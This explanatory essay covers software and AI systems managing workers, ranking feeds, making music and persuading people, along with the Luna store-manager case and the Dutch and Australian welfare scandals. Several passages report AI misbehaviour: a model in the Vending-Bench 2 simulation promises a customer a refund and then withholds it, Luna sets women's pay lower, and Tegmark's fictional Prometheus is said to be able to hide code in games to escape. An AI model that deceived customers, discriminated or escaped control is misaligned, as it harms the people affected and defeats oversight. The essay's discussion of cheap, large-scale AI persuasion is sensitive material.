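AI can take over a person's job or manage the person who does it. A robot that stocks shelves may put a shop worker out of work. If software assigns her shelves to fill, times her and recommends whether to keep her on, she still has a job, but the software does part of her manager's work. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, assess, reward or discipline workers. It could spread even if robots improve slowly, because software without robots needs people to do physical work. Lukas Petersson, whose company Andon Labs runs the Stockholm café, told *Time* that AIs will be "bottlenecked by physical labour", according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*.

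AI can get authority more easily at work than in most of life. Employers already have the right to give instructions and, within limits, to dismiss people who ignore them. They can pass much of that right to software without asking anyone. A worker can still refuse by quitting, but how much that protects her depends on her savings and on whether the next employer uses the same software.

### Which parts of a manager's job have gone to software?

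The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has the best international figures, from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. Its paper *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of the American managers said their firm had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%.

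| Managers whose firms use software to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

The nine-in-ten figure is a share of American firms, not workers, so a company that tracks only its van drivers counts as much as one that tracks everybody. The tools also need not use AI, and the definition is broad enough to include software that merely collects data about workers. Even so, more than three-quarters of the American managers said that their firms had at least ten of the 15 kinds of tool on the list.

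Scheduling and assigning work are among the most commonly automated functions in Europe. Monitoring is nearly as common. Employers have plenty to monitor, since over 90% of workers use digital devices, according to an EU-wide survey by Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues. European firms more often track hours, speed and finished tasks than conversations, health or location. Software that affects someone's pay or job is rarer. Across all six countries, 23% of managers reported tools that reward good performance and 14% reported tools that penalise poor performance.

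Most managers (60%) said these tools improved their decisions. But 28% of users said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% had trouble following the software's logic. A manager who doesn't understand why a worker got a low score can hardly explain it to her or tell whether her complaint is justified.

A company may also use AI to manage people without buying a tool for it, because a manager can ask a chatbot. Gilman (2025), in *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire*, reported that bosses were using AI for major personnel decisions on their own initiative.

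Software can also affect people before they have a manager, during hiring, which the OECD didn't ask about. Stanford researchers studied 4 million applications that one company's algorithm had screened for 156 employers, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026). They found clear racial disparities, although the company's own audits, which combined the results, had shown no bias. They also reported a 10% rate of "systemic rejection", a term that usually means an applicant is turned down by every employer they try.

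Shared software makes this kind of rejection much more likely. If ten employers each reject half of their applicants for unrelated reasons, only about one in a thousand people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all of them. If the employers all use the same score with the same cut-off, half of those people will be rejected everywhere. Real employers fall somewhere in between, but the example shows how quitting or applying elsewhere could protect workers less, even if no single employer has much power.

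Workers can't easily check their pay when software sets it separately for each job. In 2025, Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed about 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced a more flexible pricing system in 2023, most of these drivers earned less per hour, and Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not have been typical. Uber said it didn't recognise the figures.

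### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's warehouses are probably the best-documented case of software managing people on a large scale. Workers scan each item they pick or shelve, which lets the software calculate their speed and detect gaps between scans. In 2019 *The Verge* published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon told US labour officials that the system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. One Baltimore warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon replied that it coached workers before dismissing them and that supervisors could override the system.

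A US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders reported in December 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also described an internal study, Project Soteria, which had linked faster work to more injuries and recommended that Amazon pause discipline for slow workers. Amazon's executives rejected the recommendation. The company called the committee's report outdated and misleading, said that a second internal team had found the study's analysis invalid, and pointed out that its injury rate had fallen by 28% since 2019.

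Both sides' injury figures could be correct, because a rate can fall and still be high. But the figures can't show how much of the harm comes from the software, since just as many people might get hurt under a human foreman who demanded the same speed. Software can, however, time every movement workers make at almost no extra cost, which a foreman with 50 workers can't do. A target that people once met on most days can then become one they have to meet every hour.

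Couriers who work through apps have even less contact with human managers. A survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux found that they worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, or about €250 a week, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). In Germany, a study by the Technical University of Dresden put riders' traffic accidents at nearly one a year, and about five in their first year. Low pay and dangerous roads can exist without an algorithm, but some workers in Human Rights Watch's own research abroad said that ratings and bonuses had pushed them to accept unsafe orders. Couriers may be free in principle to turn down any order, but that is hard to do on €250 a week.

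### An AI manager in San Francisco

At Amazon, people choose the targets and software enforces them. Andon Labs wanted to see what an AI agent would do if it also wrote the rules. The company leased a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district for three years, at $7,500 a month according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It gave $100,000, a company card and internet access to Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, and told it to open a store and make a profit.

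Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026. Luna had chosen the stock (books, candles, prints and games), set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Luna supervises the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People at Andon helped with harder tasks such as permits.

Luna advertised for staff and held about 20 interviews by video call, with its own camera off. When one applicant remarked on this, Luna explained that it was an AI and had no face. It rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Fortune reports that Luna first hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* reports that it hired three employees before the dismissal. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. When the shop opened, the company wrote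 that, "for now," no one's livelihood depended on an AI's judgment alone.

The magazine SUCCESS reports that, early on, Luna changed the staff handbook after seeing camera footage of an employee checking a phone during a quiet hour. It also reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired. With so few employees, the gap could reflect chance or experience, but it would cost a full-time worker about $4,000 a year.

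### How Luna came to dismiss someone

The AI agent Luna wrote the handbook six days before the hire, according to Assodigitale's *San Francisco, l'agente AI Luna licenzia per la prima volta un dipendente* (2026). Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. The handbook later disappeared from Luna's memory.

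One employee came in late on 17 of the 23 shifts with a recorded clock-in time. Luna logged six of these and silently excused the other eleven. One Sunday the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Another time the employee promised to be there at 10:45, and Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" because the first hour was always quiet. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that the employee clocked in at 11:08. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), which draws on *Time*'s report, counts 27 late arrivals that Luna met with "no worries", but that number seems to cover the whole staff.

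Luna was stricter when the employee announced a trip to another store during a shift. It ordered them to turn round and come back, then checked the front-door camera, found the shop empty with the door open, and recorded a "significant performance issue".

The dismissal began when Andon Labs asked Luna to look for the handbook and for possible grounds to end the employment. Luna found the rules and proposed a documented verbal warning, since it had no earlier formal step on file. Andon then told it that formal conversations had already taken place, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the record again and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

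Reports disagree about whether Luna had warned the employee before that. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* describes months of repeated warnings and extra training from Luna, but Mint reports that Luna excused each incident at first and issued no warning. Perhaps Luna sent reminders that it never recorded as warnings, or somebody else held the formal conversations. Either way, Luna had recommended the milder step because its file had no record of a warning.

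It is more accurate to say that Luna advised on the firing, though Andon calls this the first known case of an AI boss firing a human employee. People noticed that the problem needed a decision, raised the possibility of dismissal, supplied the fact that changed Luna's answer and kept the power to refuse. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, also thinks Luna was led to its decision, and considers the shop partly a stunt. Luna had far more independent influence over hiring, pay and work schedules, though those decisions got much less attention.

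Luna then hurried to fill the vacancy and recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified. There was another late start in July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5. An employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged "no issue", and there were no consequences.

### Would another model have been stricter?

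Andon described the case on 14 August in a post titled "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". It says Luna runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and Stan on Sonnet 4.6. The company saved Luna's state and gave the same decision to seven leading models to find out whether the result depended on the model. Andon said publicly that "most models would have done the same", and Assodigitale reports that the more advanced models recommended dismissal more readily.

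This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The models got the case after people had found the handbook and asked the question, so the replay can't show whether any of them would have noticed the lateness on its own. The case was also easy. Most human managers would probably dismiss someone who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Petersson says they would have done it much sooner. A worker who is late because of a sick child would be a better test of whether models differ in how harshly they treat people.

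We can't tell from the shop's finances whether leniency was expensive. NDTV reports that the shop's balance fell by $38,814 in five months, from $100,000 in March to $61,186. Rent for five months comes to $37,500, which leaves $1,314 for everything else. One full-time worker on San Francisco's minimum wage, which is over $19 an hour, would have cost about $17,000 in that time. So either sales covered the wages and stock, or Andon paid some of the bills from another account. This means the fall in the balance is not the same as the shop's loss, and unsold stock would make the two differ further. The balance may also exclude the cost of running Luna, a kind of expense that was heavy at the café. Reports on the shop agree only that it has made sales and no profit.

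Lateness may have contributed little to this. If the average delay was half an hour and the shop would have taken $40 an hour, the 17 late starts cost it $340 in sales. Most employers spend more than that on replacing someone. The cost would be higher if customers who found the door locked didn't come back, but a manager interested only in profit could reasonably have kept the employee on for a while.

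Petersson is more worried about future AI managers. He told *Inc.* that models "are increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people might not want to live with the result if such models could fire them. One of Andon's simulations, Vending-Bench 2, gives this some support. In it, a model runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with a final balance of about $8,000, after being told to do whatever it took to make money. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay. The refund was only a few dollars, so the lie didn't earn it the record, but an owner who picked a manager by results alone would still have picked this model.

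If strict AI managers do earn more, competition would push employers towards them, much as it pushes supermarkets to automate their ordering. Workers then couldn't count on patient models like Luna beyond the early years. Luna was patient partly because it had lost the rules it was supposed to enforce, so better memory would make such a manager stricter without any change in its goals. Competition also discourages harshness, because workers leave harsh bosses when they have other options, and replacing them costs money. This protects people with scarce skills most and people like the couriers in Paris least.

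### What European law forbids

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's first law to protect people who find work through apps. A company counts as a platform if it offers a service at a distance by electronic means, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work to provide the service, and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes that this definition includes businesses people don't usually call platforms. The directive covers cleaners and translators as well as couriers, but a shop or warehouse doesn't become a platform just because it uses software to manage its staff.

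The Directive makes it easier for these workers to claim employee status. According to the Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. An app that effectively manages her can count as evidence, whatever her contract calls her.

Platforms may not leave dismissals to an algorithm. They have to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. Workers can also contest important decisions and ask a person to review them, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports. Platforms may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect personal data while she isn't working or offering to work, according to Crowell & Moring's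 *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025). They also may not predict whether she will join a union.

A platform can still use software to assign jobs, set the pay for each one and rank riders, as long as it meets the duties to explain and review decisions. Software can also recommend closing a rider's account, with a person making the decision, but that person may do little real checking. In 2023, a Dutch appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic. The drivers won under the EU's general data protection law, which already restricts decisions that software makes alone.

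Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only member states to write the Directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the Directive. Human Rights Watch found that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November.

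The delay matters because a directive binds governments first, and a courier generally can't rely on it in court against a private company until her country passes its own law. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million over a different directive, but that takes years. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute said the delays weren't especially surprising or dramatic, partly because several countries had elections. She was more concerned that some governments would use the new laws to weaken existing protections, and saw a serious risk of this in the Czech Republic.

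### What California forbids

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. Employers may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading, as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains. They must also give the employee written notice, and she can ask for a description of the data about her.

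These rules would probably have allowed Luna's dismissal. Andon could check the recommendation against clock-in times, messages and camera footage, and people did review it. The company would only have had to add the notice.

The law doesn't define "primarily", so nobody yet knows where it begins. A manager who glances at a score of 31 out of 100 and then writes that he also considered the employee's attitude may claim the score was just one factor. The penalty is $500 per violation, which a large company would hardly notice unless it committed thousands of violations. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages too, but legislators removed that provision, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. Unions can agree to waive the law in a collective contract.

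Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 because it would have imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on firms that used harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). His objection was reasonable, since that bill covered nearly every employment decision. But the narrower law leaves out hiring, evaluation, promotion and the assignment of work, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Software could cut a worker's shifts from five a week to one because it forecasts few customers. Unless a court treated the cut as discipline, the law would require no human review, and the worker might well resign without being dismissed. Starting in January 2027, a companion law bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions, but the scope of its safety exception is unclear.

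The Californian law also excludes independent contractors, who include most of the state's drivers for Uber and similar apps. It therefore doesn't help a driver in Los Angeles whose account is closed by an algorithm, while a driver in Milan can demand that a person make the decision. The Californian law does cover warehouse employees, whereas the European Directive doesn't.

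## What would it take for AI to control entertainment?

AI could take over entertainment more easily than food because entertainment doesn't need lorries to deliver it. But watching is voluntary, and a bored viewer can close an app far more easily than they can leave a job or find another supermarket.

Controlling entertainment could mean choosing what people see, making it, or changing what they want and believe. Someone can have either of the first two powers without the other. A newsagent, for example, chooses which magazines to display but doesn't write them. Changing what people want would be the most serious power, because viewers who have come to want whatever the system supplies would have no reason to stop watching.

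### How a feed decides what comes next

Software already chooses much of what people see on services such as TikTok, YouTube and Netflix. The social network X has published a large part of the code for its recommender system. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how the 2023 version worked. Each time someone opened the feed, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple model narrowed these down. A larger model then predicted how likely the user was to like, repost or reply to each remaining post, watch its video, or react badly to it. The system multiplied each probability by a fixed weight, added the results, and put the posts with the highest totals first. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes a last stage that mixes advertisements into the ranked posts.

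In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5. Suppose that a photograph of a puppy and a complaint about parking charges are competing for the top of someone's feed, and that the model makes these (invented) predictions:

| | Puppy | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a repost | 4% | 1% |
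| Chance of a reply | 1% | 2% |
| Score if a reply counts 13.5 | 0.275 | 0.305 |
| Score if a reply counts 5 | 0.190 | 0.135 |

With the old reply weight of 13.5, the puppy post scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.275 and ranks below the parking complaint. The new weight is below 10.5, which is low enough to put the puppy post first even though the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same.

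AI makes the predictions, which can be right or wrong, but people at X still choose the weights, which reflect what the company wants more of. They probably couldn't say how a new weight will affect any particular user. The version X released in 2026 makes its predictions with a model based on the chatbot Grok, but it still combines them using weights. Users have some influence too. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that the 2023 formula counted a predicted "not interested" heavily against a post, so people could improve their feeds by rejecting posts.

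Li and Gao think the main problem is that the system adds the predictions together, so a post that will get many quick likes can rise even if hardly anyone will reply to it. In their data from the 2024 US election, among posts with the same total number of reactions, replies made up 33% of reactions to those linking to unreliable sources and 46% of reactions to those linking to reliable ones. In a simulation, changing the weights barely reduced the advantage of unreliable posts and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations worked much better. But no real users took part, and replies aren't always thoughtful. Facebook gave comments far more weight than likes in 2018, and its own researchers later warned that this had rewarded outrage.

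### What happens when researchers change the feed

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, which owns both platforms, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and published the results in *Science* in 2023. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. They spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram than people with the normal feed, and they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But the researchers found no significant change in their polarisation or political knowledge. In a companion study of another 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

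Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. This weakens the results, because part of the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that limited misinformation more than usual.

A later experiment on X didn't need the company's cooperation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 volunteers use their ordinary feeds for ten days. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, and the researchers' software moved them up for some people and down for others. People's warmth towards the other party shifted by a little over 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, rising when they saw fewer hostile posts and falling when they saw more. Seeing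 more of these posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

A two-point shift is small for one person, but the researchers estimate that the average American takes about three years to shift that much. The experiment lasted ten days, so it doesn't show whether a year of the same treatment would move people much further or they would get used to it.

In the most informative study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on several issues became more conservative, by around 5 percentage points on some questions. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. This seems to be because the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists,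 and they kept following them after it was turned off. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

This may explain why the Meta experiments found so little. Those experiments removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years, and by then it may already have influenced whom they followed and what they thought. Another possible explanation is that X's algorithm promoted more partisan material than Facebook's did.

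Ranking clearly affects how long people stay, and companies that sell advertising have a strong incentive to use it to keep them longer. Its known effects on opinion are smaller and depend on what it promotes. Someone who spends an extra half-hour watching videos of people restoring old tractors has lost some sleep, but her opinions may not have changed.

### Who listens to AI music?

Entertainment has become so cheap to make that machines can easily outproduce people. Since January 2025, the French music streaming service Deezer has had software that detects AI-generated songs. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the company now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. At three minutes each, one day's tracks would take over six months to play.

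People rarely play AI songs on Deezer. AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams there, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In this kind of fraud, someone typically uploads songs and has bots play them to collect the royalties. If 85% is still about right, genuine listening to AI songs makes up less than half a percent of all streams on Deezer.

That doesn't mean listeners have rejected AI music. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason for the low share. A service that promoted AI songs might well report very different numbers. No other major service has published comparable figures, according to Anadolu Agency's *AI-generated music floods streaming platforms. What comes next for artists?*

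*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of some 53,000 subscribers who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one AI track in their library. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures describe different people, and a single song is enough to count, but many listeners evidently have AI music without knowing it.

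Deezer also often cites its 2025 survey, in which 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. If the test asked people to label each song, tossing a coin would get all three right one time in eight, so the listeners did worse than chance. Perhaps many of them assumed that anything that sounded like ordinary music was made by people.

Listeners may care less about who made a song than about whether they like it. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said that people replay AI songs they enjoy "like any normal song" but feel much less attached to the artists, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*. If he is right, AI should do best in kinds of music where listeners already feel little attachment to the artist. Consistent with this, a 2024 study for CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, projected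 that by 2028 AI would account for about 20% of streaming revenue but 60% of revenue from music libraries, which supply background music for uses such as films and advertisements.

Making songs would not by itself give a company control over music, because a song that nobody hears affects no one. The company would also have to get people to hear its songs and keep them from hearing others. Keeping them from hearing others would be particularly hard, since tens of millions of human recordings already exist and cost almost nothing to copy.

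The danger is greater if the same company both supplies the music and recommends it. A service that owned its AI songs would pay no royalties on them, so it would gain every time it added one to a playlist. Something similar has happened without AI. The journalist Liz Pelly reported in 2024 that Spotify had filled many of its mood playlists with cheap music from production companies, often under invented artists' names, and that few listeners had noticed. Kulveit and colleagues' concern about AI-made culture therefore depends heavily on who runs the recommendations.

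### A takeover that begins with films

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his 2017 book *Life 3.0* with a story in which making entertainment leads to power over everything else. A secretive team of programmers, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus that can improve itself. It first earns money by doing small online jobs that people normally do. The Omegas then look for a product that sells worldwide. They choose animated films and series over computer games because Prometheus might hide code in a game and escape.

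Prometheus watches hundreds of films, learns to predict their reviews and starts making films of its own. The profits pay for new technology, which the Omegas sell through companies that appear unrelated, and later for news channels that earn the public's trust. The Omegas turn to politics only after that. In an excerpt reprinted in Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world*, blockbusters about accidental nuclear war appear alongside documentaries and well-funded studies, and governments come under pressure to shrink their arsenals. The Omegas eventually run the world through Prometheus.

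Mind Matters objects that Tegmark never explains why Prometheus would want anything. This matters less than it seems to, because for most of the story Prometheus carries out the Omegas' plan and needs no wishes of its own. The takeover is an example of people ruling through AI.

The step from films to politics looks weaker. In 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Researchers who surveyed people before and after it found little change in their views on nuclear policy. It did affect President Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed, but a film-maker can't count on a president watching. The Omegas, however, had hundreds of films, the news and several years, and nobody has tested a campaign like that.

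### How persuasive is AI?

The best evidence on how well AI can change minds comes from conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody was told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The table gives the average change on a 100-point scale, compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic.

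| Persuader | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They picked the topics, did eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

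The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

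In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers who had raised money for charity professionally.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

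This supports only part of Tegmark's story. AI can evidently change opinions better than skilled people can, at least in writing and for a while. But it did so by answering people one at a time with many claims, and a film can't respond to its viewers. Human screenwriters also have months to prepare, so speed would help an AI much less in writing films. A modern Prometheus would probably do better with a chatbot than with a film studio.

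Persuading people through AI conversations would be cheap. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,800 words, which would cost around ten cents at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Ten million such conversations would cost about $1 million, compared with more than £300 million at the £140 an hour that the study paid its canvassers. It would be harder to get ten million people to spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with a stranger when nobody is paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that what people are exposed to usually varies far more than how persuasive each message is. Control of a popular feed, or of an assistant people already talk to every day, would therefore be more valuable than a slightly better argument.

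The fading is reassuring if people have only one such conversation, but much less so if they have one every evening, as they could with a companion app. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Tegmark's Omegas also had no competition. The experiments used models from four companies, and rival campaigns can use different ones, so some of their efforts would cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities against richer opponents. But if everyone relies on the same few suppliers, those suppliers can decide which positions their models can be used to promote.

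### Can people turn it off?

Lawmakers and courts have begun to act against designs that keep people watching. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' health. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law. It objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said TikTok might have to change the basic design of its service. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

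In the United States, the pressure has come mostly from lawsuits. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood and said they had damaged her mental health. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so her lawyers focused on the apps' design. Meta blamed her difficulties on other things in her life. One case can't settle how often such apps cause harm. Meta's share, about $4.2 million, equals roughly eleven minutes of its revenue, but thousands of similar claims are pending.

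These cases concern how much time people spend on a platform, and the evidence that ranking matters is also strongest for that outcome. Neither the Commission nor the jury had to find that an algorithm had changed anyone's opinions.

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user, but it is unclear how many people choose it. On X, where the chronological feed is one tap away, about three-quarters of the people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using the algorithmic feed when they joined the study. Many may well prefer it, but ranking by engagement doesn't always give people what they say they want. Li and Gao cite a 2025 study by Milli and colleagues in which X's algorithm promoted divisive posts that users said they would rather not see.

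Companies can also make the alternative to a profiled feed tiresome to use. Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app, until a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta in October 2025 to remember Dutch users' choice. If people have to choose the alternative again each time they open the app, low use is poor evidence that they don't want it.

In the 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier. Deezer plans to offer a switch in December that removes such music from search results, which will be a cleaner test of how many listeners act on that preference. Probably far fewer than 41% will use it, since most people don't change their settings. Deezer's earlier decision to stop recommending AI songs applied to every listener automatically.

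## Who would have to hand over the decisions, and do they?

Deezer could stop recommending AI songs to all its listeners at once because it owns the service. Most decisions about food, work and money belong to somebody else, and software can make them only if whoever holds them allows it. To stop a family's childcare allowance, a program needs access to the family's records, a payment system that acts on its output, a law under which the result is valid, and a budget. Mona, the AI manager of the Stockholm café, could compare electricity suppliers but could not use many of them because it had no BankID.

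A system therefore controls nothing until someone gives it authority, however capable it is. Once a government does, even very simple software can ruin people, as happened in the Netherlands and Australia.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays a large part of working parents' childcare costs. The tax authority paid this allowance in advance, based on parents' expected income and childcare use, and settled any difference afterwards. In 2013 it emerged that a gang had claimed benefits for Bulgarians who didn't live in the Netherlands, and politicians demanded stricter checks.

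Around the same time, the tax authority began using a statistical model that gave each application a risk score based on patterns in earlier cases. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that officials got no explanation of why an application had scored high.

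The model only selected whom to check. Officials then ruined parents by applying an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 in a year, the state paid €11,000, and she could prove she had paid €900 of her €1,000 share but not the rest. A proportional rule would have made her repay about €92, but the tax authority demanded the whole €11,000. If officials also decided that she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, she couldn't get an ordinary payment plan. Even without a model, officials sometimes cut off whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency.

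Parents could appeal, but it rarely helped. The tax authority took far too long to answer objections and left documents out of the files it gave to courts, so many parents never learned what they were supposed to have done wrong. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law, so parents could prove to a judge that their mistake was tiny and still lose.

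A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the next election and stayed in office. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used nationality. The state promised each affected parent at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 of them.

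### Robodebt

Australia's scheme was even simpler. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the tax office had a figure for their total yearly earnings. From 2016, the welfare agency's software compared the two. If they didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

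Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, her earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rule), the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

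Staff had previously treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate, and looked into about 20,000 a year. At its peak, the new system sent out that many letters in a week. It also reversed the burden of proof, so people had to find payslips from years earlier to show they didn't owe the money. Many paid because they couldn't find them, or because they assumed the government had calculated the debt correctly.

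Some people did appeal and win. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt. Decisions at his level of the tribunal were private, so other people with the same sort of debt couldn't cite them. The government could have challenged the ruling at a higher level, where decisions were published, but it accepted the loss and kept using averaging on other people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful.

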